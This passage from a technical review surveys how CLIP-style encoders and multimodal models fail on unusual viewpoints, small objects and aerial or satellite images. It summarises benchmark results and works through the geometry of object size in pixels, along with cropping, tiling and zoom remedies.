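The last column reflects more than a change in viewpoint, because the objects also differ and ImageNet-V+ contains renderings. Comparisons between models are fairer because they were all tested on the same images.

OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP score almost the same on ImageNet, but OpenCLIP scores 7.4 points higher on ImageNet-V+. They share a network design and differ most clearly in their training data. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from OpenAI's own web collection, and OpenCLIP on about 2 billion from the public LAION collection. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that the variety of the training images matters more for robustness than the training method. MetaCLIP, which Meta trained on 2.5 billion pairs from Common Crawl, an archive of web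 pages, scores another 13.2 points higher than OpenCLIP. So a model can learn much more about unusual angles from ordinary web data than OpenAI's CLIP did in 2021.

Size can't explain most of MetaCLIP's lead over OpenCLIP, because the two collections are about equally large. The selection of image-caption pairs may be part of the reason. LAION's makers kept a pair only if OpenAI's CLIP rated the image and caption as a good match, which would tend to remove correctly captioned pictures taken from angles that CLIP could not recognise. MetaCLIP's makers matched captions against a long list of words and limited the number of pairs per word, a rule that does not depend on whether any model recognises the picture. This explanation is a conjecture, because Ruan and colleagues did not vary the selection rule on its own, and the models also differ in training.

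Network size also matters. A smaller MetaCLIP network with 32-pixel patches scored 67.6% on ImageNet and 41.0% on ImageNet-V+, a gap of 26.6 points. The gap was 12.7 points for the large version, which was trained on data from the same 2.5-billion-pair collection. The data included unusual angles, but the smaller network learned less from them.

### Accuracy all round an object

*Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured CLIP's accuracy from viewpoints all around each object, rather than searching for ones where it does badly. The study used about 41,500 computer models of objects in 55 categories from ShapeNet. The models in each category are aligned, so one camera position gives a comparable view of every chair. The camera moved through 12 azimuths and 12 elevations in steps of 30°, giving 144 views per object. For each view, a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32)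 chose among the category names.

Accuracy averaged 23.8% over all views and categories. Fan and colleagues also found that accuracy at each category's best view averaged about 64%, which is 40.1 points higher.

The 23.8% average is probably low partly because of how the grid is built. Twelve elevation steps of 30° make a full circle, so the camera seems to pass over and under the object, which would include upside-down views. The average also weights all grid positions equally, although people and robots see most household objects from a fairly narrow range of angles. It applies to a camera placed at random on the grid, while the 64% applies to a camera already at the best position for the category.

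Fan and colleagues repeated the test on 4,659 objects in Habitat, a simulator of indoor scenes. The camera stood within 3 metres of each object and circled it horizontally in steps of 30°. Accuracy was 26.8% from a random view and about 67% from the best view of each object. The researchers identified the best view after seeing which views had worked, so the second figure doesn't show how well a robot could do by choosing a view in advance. If each of the 12 views had an independent 26.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed for about 98% of objects, since 1 − 0.732¹² ≈ 0.98. The observed figure was lower because CLIP failed on many objects from every side.

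Researchers trained an agent to move the camera from a random starting view through a series of steps, such as raising it by 30°. The agent is trained with reinforcement learning and rewarded when the final answer is correct. It chooses each move based on the similarities between the current image and the names of the training categories, so the same policy can work on categories not seen in training. Another module combines the CLIP vectors from all the views so far, giving less weight to confusing ones. On ShapeNet, accuracy rose from 29.6% for CLIP alone to 53.3%, with no change to CLIP.

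Part of that gain must come from having several views, regardless of how the agent chose them. Still, CLIP could already recognise many of these objects from the right viewpoint. The method needs a camera that can move, so it can't help with existing photographs.

### Hidden shape and unfamiliar views

When a model fails on a view, the fault may lie in the picture or in the model. Michalkiewicz and colleagues approached this question by measuring how fast a model's vector changes as the camera moves a little. They call the result the instability score:

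$$\mathrm{ins}_f(v)=\frac{1}{|N(v,r)|}\sum_{u\in N(v,r)}d\big(f(v),f(u)\big)$$

Here f(v) is the vector that model f produces for the image from view v, and N(v,r) is the set of views within a distance r of v, counting both position and angle. The distance d between two vectors is 1 minus their cosine similarity, and the score is the average distance between f(v) and the vectors for the views in N(v,r). In an invented example, three neighbouring views of a table have vectors at distances of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 from f(v), so the score is 0.03. For a painting seen edge-on, the distances might be 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, because moving the camera a few degrees brings the picture into sight, and the score would be 0.25.

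Michalkiewicz and colleagues computed scores for nine image models on 8,200 household products from Amazon's catalogue, each rendered from 72 angles spaced 5° apart in azimuth. They counted the 3% of views with the highest scores as unstable and sorted these into two clusters according to their vectors. The tighter cluster contained mostly accidental views, in which the object shrinks to a line or a strip. They treated the rest as rare views, meaning views unlike the model's training images.

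The next table shows how this affected CLIP's accuracy, in per cent. In the first column, an answer is correct if the right name is among the five closest, because many of Amazon's categories overlap. The second column uses the CO3D videos of real objects, and only the closest name counts. For the last column, the researchers trained a simple classifier on CLIP's vectors and tested it on products left out of its training data.

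| Type of view | Amazon products, zero-shot, top five | Real objects, zero-shot, top one | Amazon products, trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 68.7 | 78.6 | 89.6 |
| Rare | 42.6 | 68.5 | 74.0 |
| Accidental | 3.0 | 48.4 | 63.2 |

The trained classifier got 63.2% from the same model's vectors, compared with 3.0% using category names. Some of what it learned may be specific to the catalogue. If nearly every product that looks like a thin upright line is a piece of wall art, a classifier can learn that rule without seeing any picture on the canvas. Even so, the vectors kept more information about the object than matching them to category names revealed. The drop was smaller on real objects, where the background was visible and few views were perfectly edge-on.

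Comparing the models is more informative than any single model's accuracy, because all of them should fail on a picture that lacks the information needed to recognize the object. As the first section mentioned, the nine models' sets of accidental views overlapped by 0.52 on average, and their sets of rare views by only 0.12. The models therefore struggle with edge-on paintings mostly because the picture has lost information, and with mattresses seen from the front mostly because of learned bias.

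An overlap of 0.12 is low, but well above the roughly 0.015 that two models would reach if each picked 3% of all views at random. So the models share some of their bias, as one would expect if they all learned mainly from pictures taken at familiar angles. The clustering adds noise to these figures, because its labels for accidental views matched a human annotator's 78% of the time on average, and only 69% for CLIP.

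Like invariance, stability doesn't guarantee a correct name, which matters for views from above. If CLIP classified a chair as a stool from every angle between 60° and 90° of elevation, all those views could still count as stable under this score.

A second classifier could usually predict from a single vector whether the view was unstable. For CLIP, it was right 88.5% of the time on the Amazon products and 72.4% on the real objects. A robot could use these predictions to decide when to look again from another position.

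### People and models on rotated objects

People can recognize most objects from odd angles, so comparing models with people is another way to tell whether a picture is hard or a model is biased. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 147 images of 51 objects, upright and rotated, without a background. Twenty-four people and twelve models chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the people and some of the models.

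| Observer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0 | 96.6 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| SigLIP, a contrastive model | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| SWAG, the best network trained without language | 100 | 70.1 |
| People, image shown for 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2 | 45.8 |

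Random guessing gives 50%, so the gaps are larger than they look. If an observer guessed at random whenever it failed to recognise an object, 84.8% correct would mean it recognised about 70% of the objects, and 70.1% would mean about 40%.

However, the way the researchers picked the images makes the networks look worse. They showed 180 random rotations of each object to a network, EfficientNet, then selected 51 rotated images it had named correctly and 45 it had got wrong. They also took the wrong answer option from EfficientNet's guesses. The five networks trained without language averaged 80.0% on the images EfficientNet had got right and 54.2%, close to chance, on the others. People did equally well on both.

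Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge this bias and point out that people still did better than SWAG on the easier images, scoring nearly 100% against its 82%. They also cite earlier work in which EfficientNet failed on about 14.5% of random poses. Weighting the two groups by that share would raise the five networks' score from 67% to about 76%. This rough correction suggests that the test exaggerates a real gap between networks and people.

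People needed time to get their high scores. Without a time limit, they took about two seconds per image, but they scored only 88.4% on rotated objects when they saw each image for 150 milliseconds. At 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the networks but made different mistakes. The networks called a stretcher a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches. People with limited viewing time mostly got the stretcher right, but confused a jellyfish with a lampshade of similar shape and colour.

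The Gemini result matters most for anyone using current models, because it shows that poor recognition of rotated objects is not an unavoidable result of learning from the web. In 2024, Gemini 1.5, a multimodal language model, was already nearly as good as people at this task. It is unclear from this test why it did so well, since Google publishes little about its training data. Accepting both images and text can't be the whole explanation, because the two Claude models do that too. All these models are now out of date, and there may be no published repeat of the test with 2026 models. Gemini 1.5 came so close to the ceiling that the test would probably no longer separate the best current models from people.

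Newer image encoders are not always steadier across camera angles. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis*, Lilova, Bibo and colleagues (2025) compared seven encoders on video frames of real objects in 15 categories, including sofas, microwaves and toy cows. They stored the vectors of labelled patches seen from one angle, then used the most similar stored patches to label each patch of a picture taken from a new angle, up to 90° away. They scored the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 1.

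DINOv3, a recent model trained without captions, scored 0.773 and CLIP scored 0.701. SigLIP 2, a contrastive model from 2025, scored only 0.481. It also scored only 0.564 when the researchers stored views from four angles, so much of its deficit does not come from the change of angle. Relative to their scores at the stored angle, all the encoders lost the most in the first steps away from it. The test measures how well a model finds an object's outline and uses no category names, so a good score does not guarantee good zero-shot classification.

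### Do models understand words for viewpoints?

If a model connected the phrase "from above" with overhead pictures, a user could put the angle in the prompt. *Paparazzi* tested this on CLIP in 2023 with rendered cars, airplanes, motorbikes, mugs and benches, whose front, back, left, right, top and bottom views all look clearly different. It rendered each object from 1,002 points spread evenly over a sphere around it, and CLIP scored how well each picture matched a description such as "a picture of a car from the front".

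On the rendered objects, CLIP's highest-scoring picture showed the requested view only 4.4% of the time. Its scores around a car followed nearly the same pattern whether the prompt named a view or only the car, and some of the top-scoring pictures were nonsensical close-ups or angles. Further training on rendered views raised the 4.4% figure to between 62% and 81%, so the network could represent the difference between views once it had examples with the right words.

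A search of LAION-5B suggests that captions are a cause. When the researchers searched for a car "from the bottom", none of the top three results showed the underside of a car, but when they searched with a picture of a car's underside, they found dozens. One would expect this if the captions of those pictures leave out the angle. Searching for airplanes "from the bottom" did work, probably because people normally see and photograph flying airplanes from below.

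Naming the viewpoint does help with some models, though. *Frozen Scenes, Shifting Winners* (Lam, Li and Lyu, 2026) examined 19 automatic measures of how well a picture matches a text, most of them contrastive models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. Developers use such measures to compare programs that generate 3D rooms from a description. The researchers took 300 finished rooms and changed only the camera, the lighting or the caption. Their standard picture looked straight down into the room. Captions that included "top-down" scored 6% above the average for all the viewpoint wordings, and captions with no viewpoint word scored 11% below it.

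Higher scores for "top-down" could come from the phrase itself, whatever the picture shows. To test for this, the rooms were also rendered at a pitch of 45°. For one model, the advantage of the top-down caption shrank at 45°, as it should if the model connects the words with the view. The change was much smaller for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, and GPT-4o, used as a judge, showed none. Adding the viewpoint to a prompt may therefore help with one model and do little with another, so users have to test it.

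Moving the camera from looking straight down to eye level also changed the scores of the CLIP encoders by 21% to 39%, and the score of one BLIP-2 measure by 168%, although the room stayed the same. The program kept the room the same size in the frame, so distance was not the cause. Scores on nearly all the measures were highest for pictures taken at a shallow pitch.

Some of this change in score is justified, because a picture taken at eye level shows different things from one taken from the ceiling. Lam and colleagues asked people to judge some of the same pictures. In 14 of 25 pairs that differed only in the camera, people saw no difference in how well the pictures matched the text. Yet the automatic scores for those pairs differed by as much as they did for rooms with scrambled furniture, where people spotted the scrambling 82% of the time. So at least part of the change in score comes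 from the models rather than from what the pictures show.

As in the bicycle example, scores can change without changing which candidate comes first. When Lam and colleagues ranked the room generators, the top-ranked generator changed under some setting for 18 of the 19 measures, but none of these reversals held up after they corrected for the 110,295 comparisons they had searched. Scores from different camera angles are hard to compare directly, but rankings within one angle are steadier.

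## Distance and object size in pixels

A camera that rises above a car shows it from a less familiar angle and usually from farther away, so the car also covers fewer pixels. Having fewer pixels can make a model fail at any angle. Most of the rendered tests in the last section showed the object fairly large, so they provide little evidence about the effect of distance.

### From flying height to pixels

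The ground sampling distance is the length of ground that one image pixel covers. Take a camera that points straight down from height h, with a field of view θ, the angle between the left and right edges of its picture. The distance on the ground from the point below the camera to the edge of the frame is h·tan(θ/2), so the whole frame covers twice that. Dividing by the image width N in pixels gives the ground sampling distance g. Dividing an object's length ℓ by g gives its length in pixels, p:

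$$g=\frac{2h\tan(\theta/2)}{N},\qquad p=\frac{\ell}{g}$$

A drone at 100 m with a 73.7° field of view covers 2 × 100 × 0.75 = 150 m of ground. The table shows how many pixels a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide takes up as software shrinks the image.

| Image width (pixels) | Ground per pixel | Car length (pixels) | Car width (pixels) | Car length in 14-pixel patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.75 cm | 120 | 48 | 8.6 |
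| 1,000 | 15 cm | 30 | 12 | 2.1 |
| 224 | 67 cm | 6.7 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

Shrinking an image from 4,000 to 1,000 pixels wide mostly removes detail. A 20 cm door mirror goes from about 5 pixels across to about 1. The car's outline remains and covers roughly two patches, though the car parked next to it may fall in the same patches.

At 224 pixels, the usual input size for older CLIP models, one patch covers a square of ground 9.4 m on a side, enough for about seven parked cars. A single token then has to represent the cars and the asphalt, so a model may still recognise a car park but will struggle to count the cars or describe one of them.

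The same position error also matters more when the car covers fewer pixels. Detection tests measure overlap as the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover, and often require at least 50%. If a detector draws a box of the right size but places it 3 pixels too far along the car's length, the overlap is 95% when the car is 120 pixels long and 38% when it is 6.7 pixels long.

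A larger input doesn't always give the language model more tokens. Gemma 3 averages its patches, so each final token also covers 9.4 m of ground in this example, although the averaging can preserve some detail about individual cars.

Satellite images start with far fewer pixels per object. At 30 cm of ground per pixel, about the finest commercial satellites offer, the car is only 15 pixels long. *GeoScope* (2026), a paper on answering questions about very large satellite images, gives the example of a scene 10,000 pixels on a side. Shrinking that scene to 2.5 million pixels in total leaves the car about 2 pixels long.

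### Tests that change the size of the object

To vary object size without changing the angle, Google researchers cut 614 objects out of photographs and pasted them, upright and centred, onto plain backgrounds at sizes from 1% to 100% of the image area (*SI-SCORE*, Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021). The CLIP models they tested were weaker overall than ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, so they expressed each model's accuracy as a share of its own best score. On this measure, the CLIP models seemed slightly more robust than ResNet-50 on small objects and less robust on medium-sized ones. There is therefore little sign that learning from web captions made CLIP unusually bad at small objects.

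CLIP did get worse as objects shrank, though. In *DetailCLIP*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested how well it matched photographs with the names of things in them, using subsets with smaller and smaller objects. Recall for the top result was 8.6% on all the photographs, 5.8% where the largest object filled at most a tenth of the picture, and 4.0% where it filled at most a hundredth. The downward trend is more reliable than the figures, because the subsets contain different photographs and, as the researchers warn, many objects in this collection have no label.

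Rizzoli, Alghisi and colleagues (*CIVET*, 2025) ran a more controlled test on multimodal models from 2024. They took one picture each of a giraffe, an elephant and a zebra, and placed each picture in every cell of a 9×9 grid, one cell at a time. The model had to choose among the three animals, so guessing would score 33%. They repeated the test with each animal at half the width and height, and with three image sizes. The table gives accuracy in per cent for two of the models.

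| Image width (pixels) | Animal | Qwen2-VL 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 336 | half size | 28 | 40 |
| 336 | full size | 60 | 55 |
| 672 | half size | 58 | 41 |
| 672 | full size | 86 | 91 |
| 1,344 | half size | 88 | 44 |
| 1,344 | full size | 97 | 91 |

Qwen2-VL's accuracy depends on how many pixels the animal covers, and hardly at all on how much of the picture it fills. A half-size animal in a 672-pixel image covers as many pixels as a full-size one in a 336-pixel image, and Qwen2-VL scores 58% on the first and 60% on the second. On the next pair with matching pixel counts, it scores 88% and 86%. Qwen2-VL can process images at their original size, so a larger image gave it more pixels to use.

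LLaVA-NeXT's CLIP encoder accepts only 336×336 pixels, so the model has to resize larger images or cut them up. Larger images helped it with full-size animals, but it stayed near 40% on half-size ones. Extra pixels therefore help only if they reach the encoder.

The same halving lowered the models' scores by at most 9 points when they had to name the shape of a plain square, circle, triangle or star. Shrinking obscures simple outlines less than the features that distinguish an elephant from a zebra. This matters for views from above, where many objects have similar outlines and small details distinguish a van from an ambulance.

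### What current services do to a large photograph

All of these models are now old. Current ones accept far larger images but still have limits. In *Know When to Zoom*, Vohra and Xu (2026) measured these limits in seven models from four developers and worked out how each service treats a large image. The next table applies their results to the drone photograph above, assuming it is 4,000×3,000 pixels.

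| Model and setting | Image the model receives | Length of the car (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, default | 4,000×3,000 | 120 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4,000×3,008 | 120 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, default | about 2,300 wide (estimated) | about 69 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2,212×1,659 | 66 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, "high" setting | 1,824×1,368 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | about 1,300 wide (estimated) | about 39 |

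In every case the car is much larger than the 7 pixels that a 224-pixel CLIP model would receive. But from 400 m, each figure would be a quarter as large, and Claude would receive a car about 17 pixels long. OpenAI's default setting keeps images at full size but rejects any that need more than 30,000 patches of 32×32 pixels, such as a 7,680×4,320 photograph.

Vohra and Xu tested how much detail survives by printing random five-character codes on plain grey images of four sizes and recording the height of the smallest letters that each model read correctly half the time. On 1,024-pixel images, that height was 6 pixels or less for every model. On 8,000-pixel images, it was 12.0 pixels for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13.2 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, both up from 4.2.

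Shrinking the images caused most of this loss for Claude, as a test with the smaller image limit of earlier versions shows. On the largest images, the newer limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side, so if shrinking is the cause, the smallest readable letters should be 1.74 times as tall under the old limit. The measured ratios were 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Sonnet 5.5.

Shrinking isn't the whole explanation, because Qwen's smallest readable letters grew from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across three image sizes that its service leaves untouched. A larger image also gives a model more to search. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe*, treat these as separate causes. They measure the first by the number of tokens an object spans on each side:

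$$S=\frac{m\,s}{t}$$

Here m is the object's size in the original image (the square root of its width times its height, in pixels), s is the factor by which the image shrinks, and t is the width of a token in pixels. Our car has m = √(120×48) ≈ 76. Claude shrinks the photograph by a factor of 0.553 and uses 28-pixel tokens, so S is about 1.5. From 200 metres, S would be about 0.75.

Shi and colleagues asked 12 models, including GPT-6.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4, to find every copy of a given object in an image. Recall, the share of copies found, rose gradually with S. Depending on the model, recall reached half at an S between below 0.3 and 1.28, and the researchers recommend at least 1.5. Newer models need fewer tokens per object. Most of the test images were drawings, floor plans and artificial images, so the threshold could differ for vehicles seen from above.

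The second cause is how much a model has to search and report in one request. On architectural drawings, the researchers packed eight tiles into one request to GPT-5.6 without changing the size of the objects, and recall fell from 0.77 to 0.47. A photograph of a large car park taken from high up has both problems because it contains many small objects.

### People and models on small objects

People can still identify many small objects that models miss. Han, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?*, wrote 18,204 multiple-choice questions about objects that cover at most 1,024 pixels, the area of a 32×32 square. The pictures show road, aerial and underwater scenes. GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score of the 15 models, 59.0%, while people scored 82.5% and guessing would score 25%. On the aerial pictures, the best model, InternVL3.5-14B,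 scored 58.6% and people scored 82.7%.

The objects in the road pictures are just as small as those in the aerial pictures, but the view is more familiar. GPT-5.2 scored 61.2% on the road pictures and 56.9% on the aerial ones, while people scored 84.9% and 82.7%. Models were already far behind people on small objects in road scenes, and GPT-5.2's gap was only about 2 points wider on the aerial pictures. The scenes and categories also differ, so this is only a rough sign that size matters more than angle in this test.

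The human scores are probably less precise than they look. They are all multiples of 4% on the six kinds of aerial question and of 1/21 on the road questions, so people may have answered only about 25 and 21 questions of each kind. Some of the pictures are more than 4,000 pixels wide, and a service that halves the width of such a picture leaves a 32-pixel object only 16 pixels across. The models' low scores therefore don't show that they failed to recognise what they received.

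### Cropping, tiling and zooming

The simplest remedy for lost pixels is to crop the original photograph and give the model the crop at full size. A crop from the original still contains the detail that is lost when a service shrinks the picture, and enlarging the shrunken picture can't restore that detail. Enlarging the crop can also help, because the object then spans more tokens. In the *GeoScope* example, the car is about 2 pixels long in the shrunken scene and about 45 in an enlarged 256-pixel crop.

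*Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (Saranrittichai, Munoz and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to crop images to the main object before CLIP classifies them. A large CLIP model scored 75.2% on 12,419 ImageNet pictures, but 64.8% on those where the object filled no more than a fifth of the frame. The method took CLIP's five best guesses and used an open-vocabulary detector, a model that draws boxes around objects named in a text prompt, to find a box for each. It then kept the most confident box and ran CLIP again on that crop. This raised accuracy on the small objects only to 66.0%, or to 66.9% when the results were averaged over crops of several sizes.

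Cropping recovered little of the 10-point drop, perhaps because the pictures of small objects are also harder in other ways. Very tight crops reduced accuracy. In one picture of a tiny space shuttle, the crop gave little weight to the distant ground, which would have helped to distinguish the shuttle from a missile.

Hou and colleagues studied the same trade-off on top-down pictures in *TDBench*. They chose questions on which all their models had done badly, cropped the pictures by different amounts, and asked whether an object was present. As the object filled more of the frame, accuracy rose and then fell. GPT-4o did best when the object filled about 0.8% of the crop, while the open models did best at 2% to 4%. Beyond 6% every model got worse, which they attribute to lost resolution and context. Choosing questions that the models had got wrong would explain some of the initial rise, but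 it can't explain the later fall.

In the 4,000×3,000 drone photograph, the car fills about 0.05% of the frame. It would fill 0.8% of a crop of about 850×850 pixels, and between 2% and 4% of a square crop 380 to 540 pixels on a side. These targets are based on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models that keep more pixels may do well with wider crops.

Vohra and Xu tested tiling on current models with 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photographs. They sent each photograph either whole or as an overview with up to nine overlapping tiles. Tiles raised accuracy by 11.1 to 14.5 points for the Claude and Gemini models. GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 83.7%, mostly because OpenAI's default setting had rejected 215 of the whole photographs. They also tried asking the model which part of the photograph it needed to see, then sending a full-size crop of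 that part with an overview. This did about as well as tiling and used roughly 40% as many image tokens.

The 130 remote-sensing questions in this test are the most relevant to views from above. On these questions, tiles raised Sonnet 5.5's accuracy from 60.0% to 80.8%, and the two-step zoom raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's from 61.5% to 79.2%. The camera angle was the same before and after, so about 20 points of these models' errors came from the size of the details or the amount of image to search. The angle or hard questions could still account for some of the remaining errors.

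Tiles also helped when Claude had received the photograph at full size. Sonnet gained 5.3 points in that case, compared with 17.2 points when the service had shrunk the photograph. The gain at full size fits the finding by Shi and colleagues that a model misses more when it has to search more at once.

Shi and colleagues found that splitting an image into tiles raised recall by 0.10 to 0.46 on average for objects that spanned fewer than 1.5 tokens, as long as no tile showed them at a smaller scale than the whole image did. Some splitting methods first resize the image to a standard scale, which can make objects smaller, and these lowered recall by 0.01 to 0.22. A plain 2×2 split cut through 9% to 19% of the objects in their test, so neighbouring tiles should overlap by at least the width of one object. Raising the resolution enough to double the number of tokens along each side of an object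 quadruples the number of tokens for the whole scene.

A user often can't tell from the answer that a detail was lost. Vohra and Xu looked at questions that models got right when the photograph was split into tiles but wrong when given the whole photograph. Claude and Gemini chose "cannot tell" about half the time. Gemini gave a confident wrong answer in 43% to 48% of all these cases, and Claude in 5% to 9%. For Claude, tiling only after an unsure reply worked nearly as well as tiling every time. For Gemini, Vohra and Xu recommend always using the two-step zoom.

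A rule that checked the size of details beforehand, and zoomed only when a 16-pixel detail would become unreadable, missed most of the gain for Claude and Gemini. In one of the three question sets, the objects had a median shorter side of 36 pixels, and tiles still helped by 8 to 18 points. Reading a printed letter evidently takes fewer pixels than answering a question about an object.

### Flying lower

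A drone can also make an object cover more pixels by descending. Hou and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, by placing cameras 5 to 150 m above the same scenes at a constant image resolution. Accuracy at saying whether an object was present generally fell with height, but the best height was 5 m for bicycles and motorcycles, 10 m for cars, and 15 m for trucks and buses. The best height for bicycles may be below 5 m, the lowest height tested.

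Hou and colleagues think models do worse on large objects at very low heights because the objects no longer fit in the frame. The geometry supports this. With the 73.7° lens of the earlier example, the frame covers 7.5 m of ground from a height of 5 m, which is too little for a 12 m bus, and 22.5 m from a height of 15 m, which is enough.

In a separate test, *TDBench* shifted crops so that the edge cut off part of the object while the object's size stayed the same. Accuracy stayed at 90% or more until only about 60% to 70% of the object remained in the picture. A drone or a cropping program can therefore cut off a little of an object's edge to get more pixels on the rest.

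### Telling lost pixels from an unfamiliar angle

Cropping changes how large an object appears but not which of its surfaces are visible. If a drone photographs a bus from directly above, every crop shows the roof, and encoding the crop with more tokens will not reveal the doors or the windscreen. If bus roofs were rare in the training data, the model may still match a sharper picture of the roof more closely to "container" than to "bus". Flying the drone straight down towards the bus has the same limit, because the camera stays directly overhead.

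Extra pixels can still help indirectly by showing details such as roof hatches, a route number or protruding mirrors, which a multimodal language model could use to identify the object. Viewpoint and size in pixels can therefore interact, and a model might recognize an object from a steep angle when it is large in the image but fail from the same angle when it is small.

Tests with real drones rarely separate the effects of altitude, view and object size, because these tend to change together. *The Gap Is in the Geometry* (2026), a review of research on aerial video, lists all three among the factors that control accuracy. *UAVBench and UAVIT-1M* (2026) found that general-purpose models mostly did better at low altitude, while models specialised in remote sensing often improved with height. Losing pixels can't explain that improvement, so the specialised models are probably adapted to objects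 at the scale of satellite images.

Changing the pitch at a constant height doesn't isolate the angle either. For a car in the centre of the frame on flat ground, the distance from the camera is

$$d=\frac{h}{\sin e}$$

where e is the elevation, which equals the pitch here. At a height of 100 m, the car is 100 m away at 90° and 200 m away at 30°. As the view becomes more familiar, the car shrinks to half its length in pixels, so the two effects partly cancel and the experiment understates the effect of the angle.

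An experiment could avoid this by fixing the distance and setting the height to d·sin e. For a distance of 100 m, the drone would fly at 100 m for a pitch of 90°, at 87 m for 60°, at 71 m for 45° and at 50 m for 30°. Software could then shrink each photograph to several sizes, which closely imitates flying farther away at the same angle. Each car would appear at every combination of angle and size, and researchers could fit

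$$A=a+b\log_2 p+c_e+k_e\log_2 p$$

A is accuracy and p is the car's length in pixels at the chosen distance, which is the same at every angle. b is the number of points gained each time p doubles, c_e is the effect of the angle, and k_e measures how the gain from extra pixels varies with the angle. If accuracy at 90° caught up with accuracy at 30° once the car was large enough, zooming in would be the right fix. If a gap remained at every size, that would suggest the angle was the cause, and closing the gap would take a model that had learned the view from above.

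Real photographs now exist for part of this analysis. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) photographed vehicles from several heights and angles for *RSLiveBench-UAV*, recorded the height and pitch of each shot, and matched the pictures that show the same vehicle. Scores varied with both height and pitch. Because the vehicles are identified, researchers could compare views in which the same car covers a similar number of pixels.

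## Naming scenes and objects in satellite and aerial images

Contrastive models are fairly good at labeling whole satellite images, for example as "airport" or "forest". Open-vocabulary detectors do much worse at finding and naming the individual objects in them. Camera angle is only one of several ways these images differ from street photographs.

### Naming a whole scene

When OpenAI introduced CLIP in 2021, it listed satellite images among the model's weak points. It had tested CLIP on two image collections, EuroSAT and RESISC45. EuroSAT has satellite images in ten categories, such as river, pasture and residential area. Each image is 64 pixels wide, and each pixel covers a patch of ground 10 metres across. RESISC45 has aerial images in 45 categories, from golf courses to railway stations.

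The table compares the zero-shot accuracy (%) of CLIP ViT-L/14 with that of a simple classifier that OpenAI trained on the same encoder's output, using labelled images from each collection.

| Collection | Categories | Zero-shot, using names | Trained classifier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 75.3 | 83.9 | 8.6 |
| RESISC45 | 45 | 71.6 | 94.1 | 22.5 |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 59.9 | 98.2 | 38.3 |

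The classifier's 98.2% accuracy on EuroSAT means that the output of CLIP's encoder contained nearly all the information needed to tell the ten categories apart, although the encoder had probably seen few such images. Most of the errors therefore arose in matching images to names, and that step reduced accuracy far more on satellite images than on ImageNet. Some of the gap between the classifier and name matching may have other causes. A trained classifier can pick up quirks of a dataset, and this one used the encoder's output from just before the last step, which may hold more detail than the final vector.

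Roberts, Han and Albanie (2023) gathered 27 collections of satellite and aerial images in *SATIN*, with between 2 and 87 categories each. For most collections, they averaged the text vectors for "a satellite photo of" and "an aerial photo of" each category. The largest CLIP model they tested scored between 10% and 84%, depending on the collection.

| Collection | Categories | Ground per pixel | Image width (pixels) | CLIP accuracy (%) |
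|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHU-RS19 | 19 types of land use | 0.5 m | 600 | 84 |
| RESISC45 | 45 types of land use | 0.2–30 m | 256 | 69 |
| EuroSAT | 10 types of land use | 10 m | 64 | 56 |
| SAT-4 | 4 types of land cover | 1 m | 28 | 45 |
| BCS Scenes | 4 types of land cover, in false colour | 5 m | 64 | 28 |
| Canadian Cropland | 10 crops | 10 m | 64 | 10 |

EuroSAT and Canadian Cropland both show land from above, and they have the same image width and number of categories. Each pixel also covers the same amount of ground. CLIP scored 56% on EuroSAT but only 10%, which is chance level, on Canadian Cropland. Since the camera angle and number of pixels are the same, the difference probably comes from the categories. Telling a river from a housing estate is much easier than telling one crop from another. Roberts and colleagues note that people also find these crops hard to distinguish, though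 classifiers trained on labelled images do far better than chance.

When there are only two categories, a model can also score well above 50% without being able to tell them apart. On a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if an image shows a ship, CLIP, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 all scored exactly 75%. If three quarters of the images had no ship, a model could get that score by answering "no ship" every time.

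CLIP scores well above chance even when it has to choose from longer lists of categories. In a September 2026 paper on adapting CLIP to other satellite sensors such as radar, Miao, Yao and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as a baseline and reported its zero-shot accuracy on four collections. It scored 69.5% on AID (30 categories), 85.8% on WHU-RS19 (19), 80.9% on Optimal-31 (31) and 63.7% on RS-C11 (11). Guessing would score between 3% and 9%. The model can therefore name most of these scenes correctly, though it is not reliable enough to make a map.

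The lowest of these four scores is on RS-C11, even though it has the fewest categories and very sharp images, with 0.2 metres of ground per pixel. Its categories are probably easier to confuse with one another, which would matter more than how many there are or how sharp the images are.

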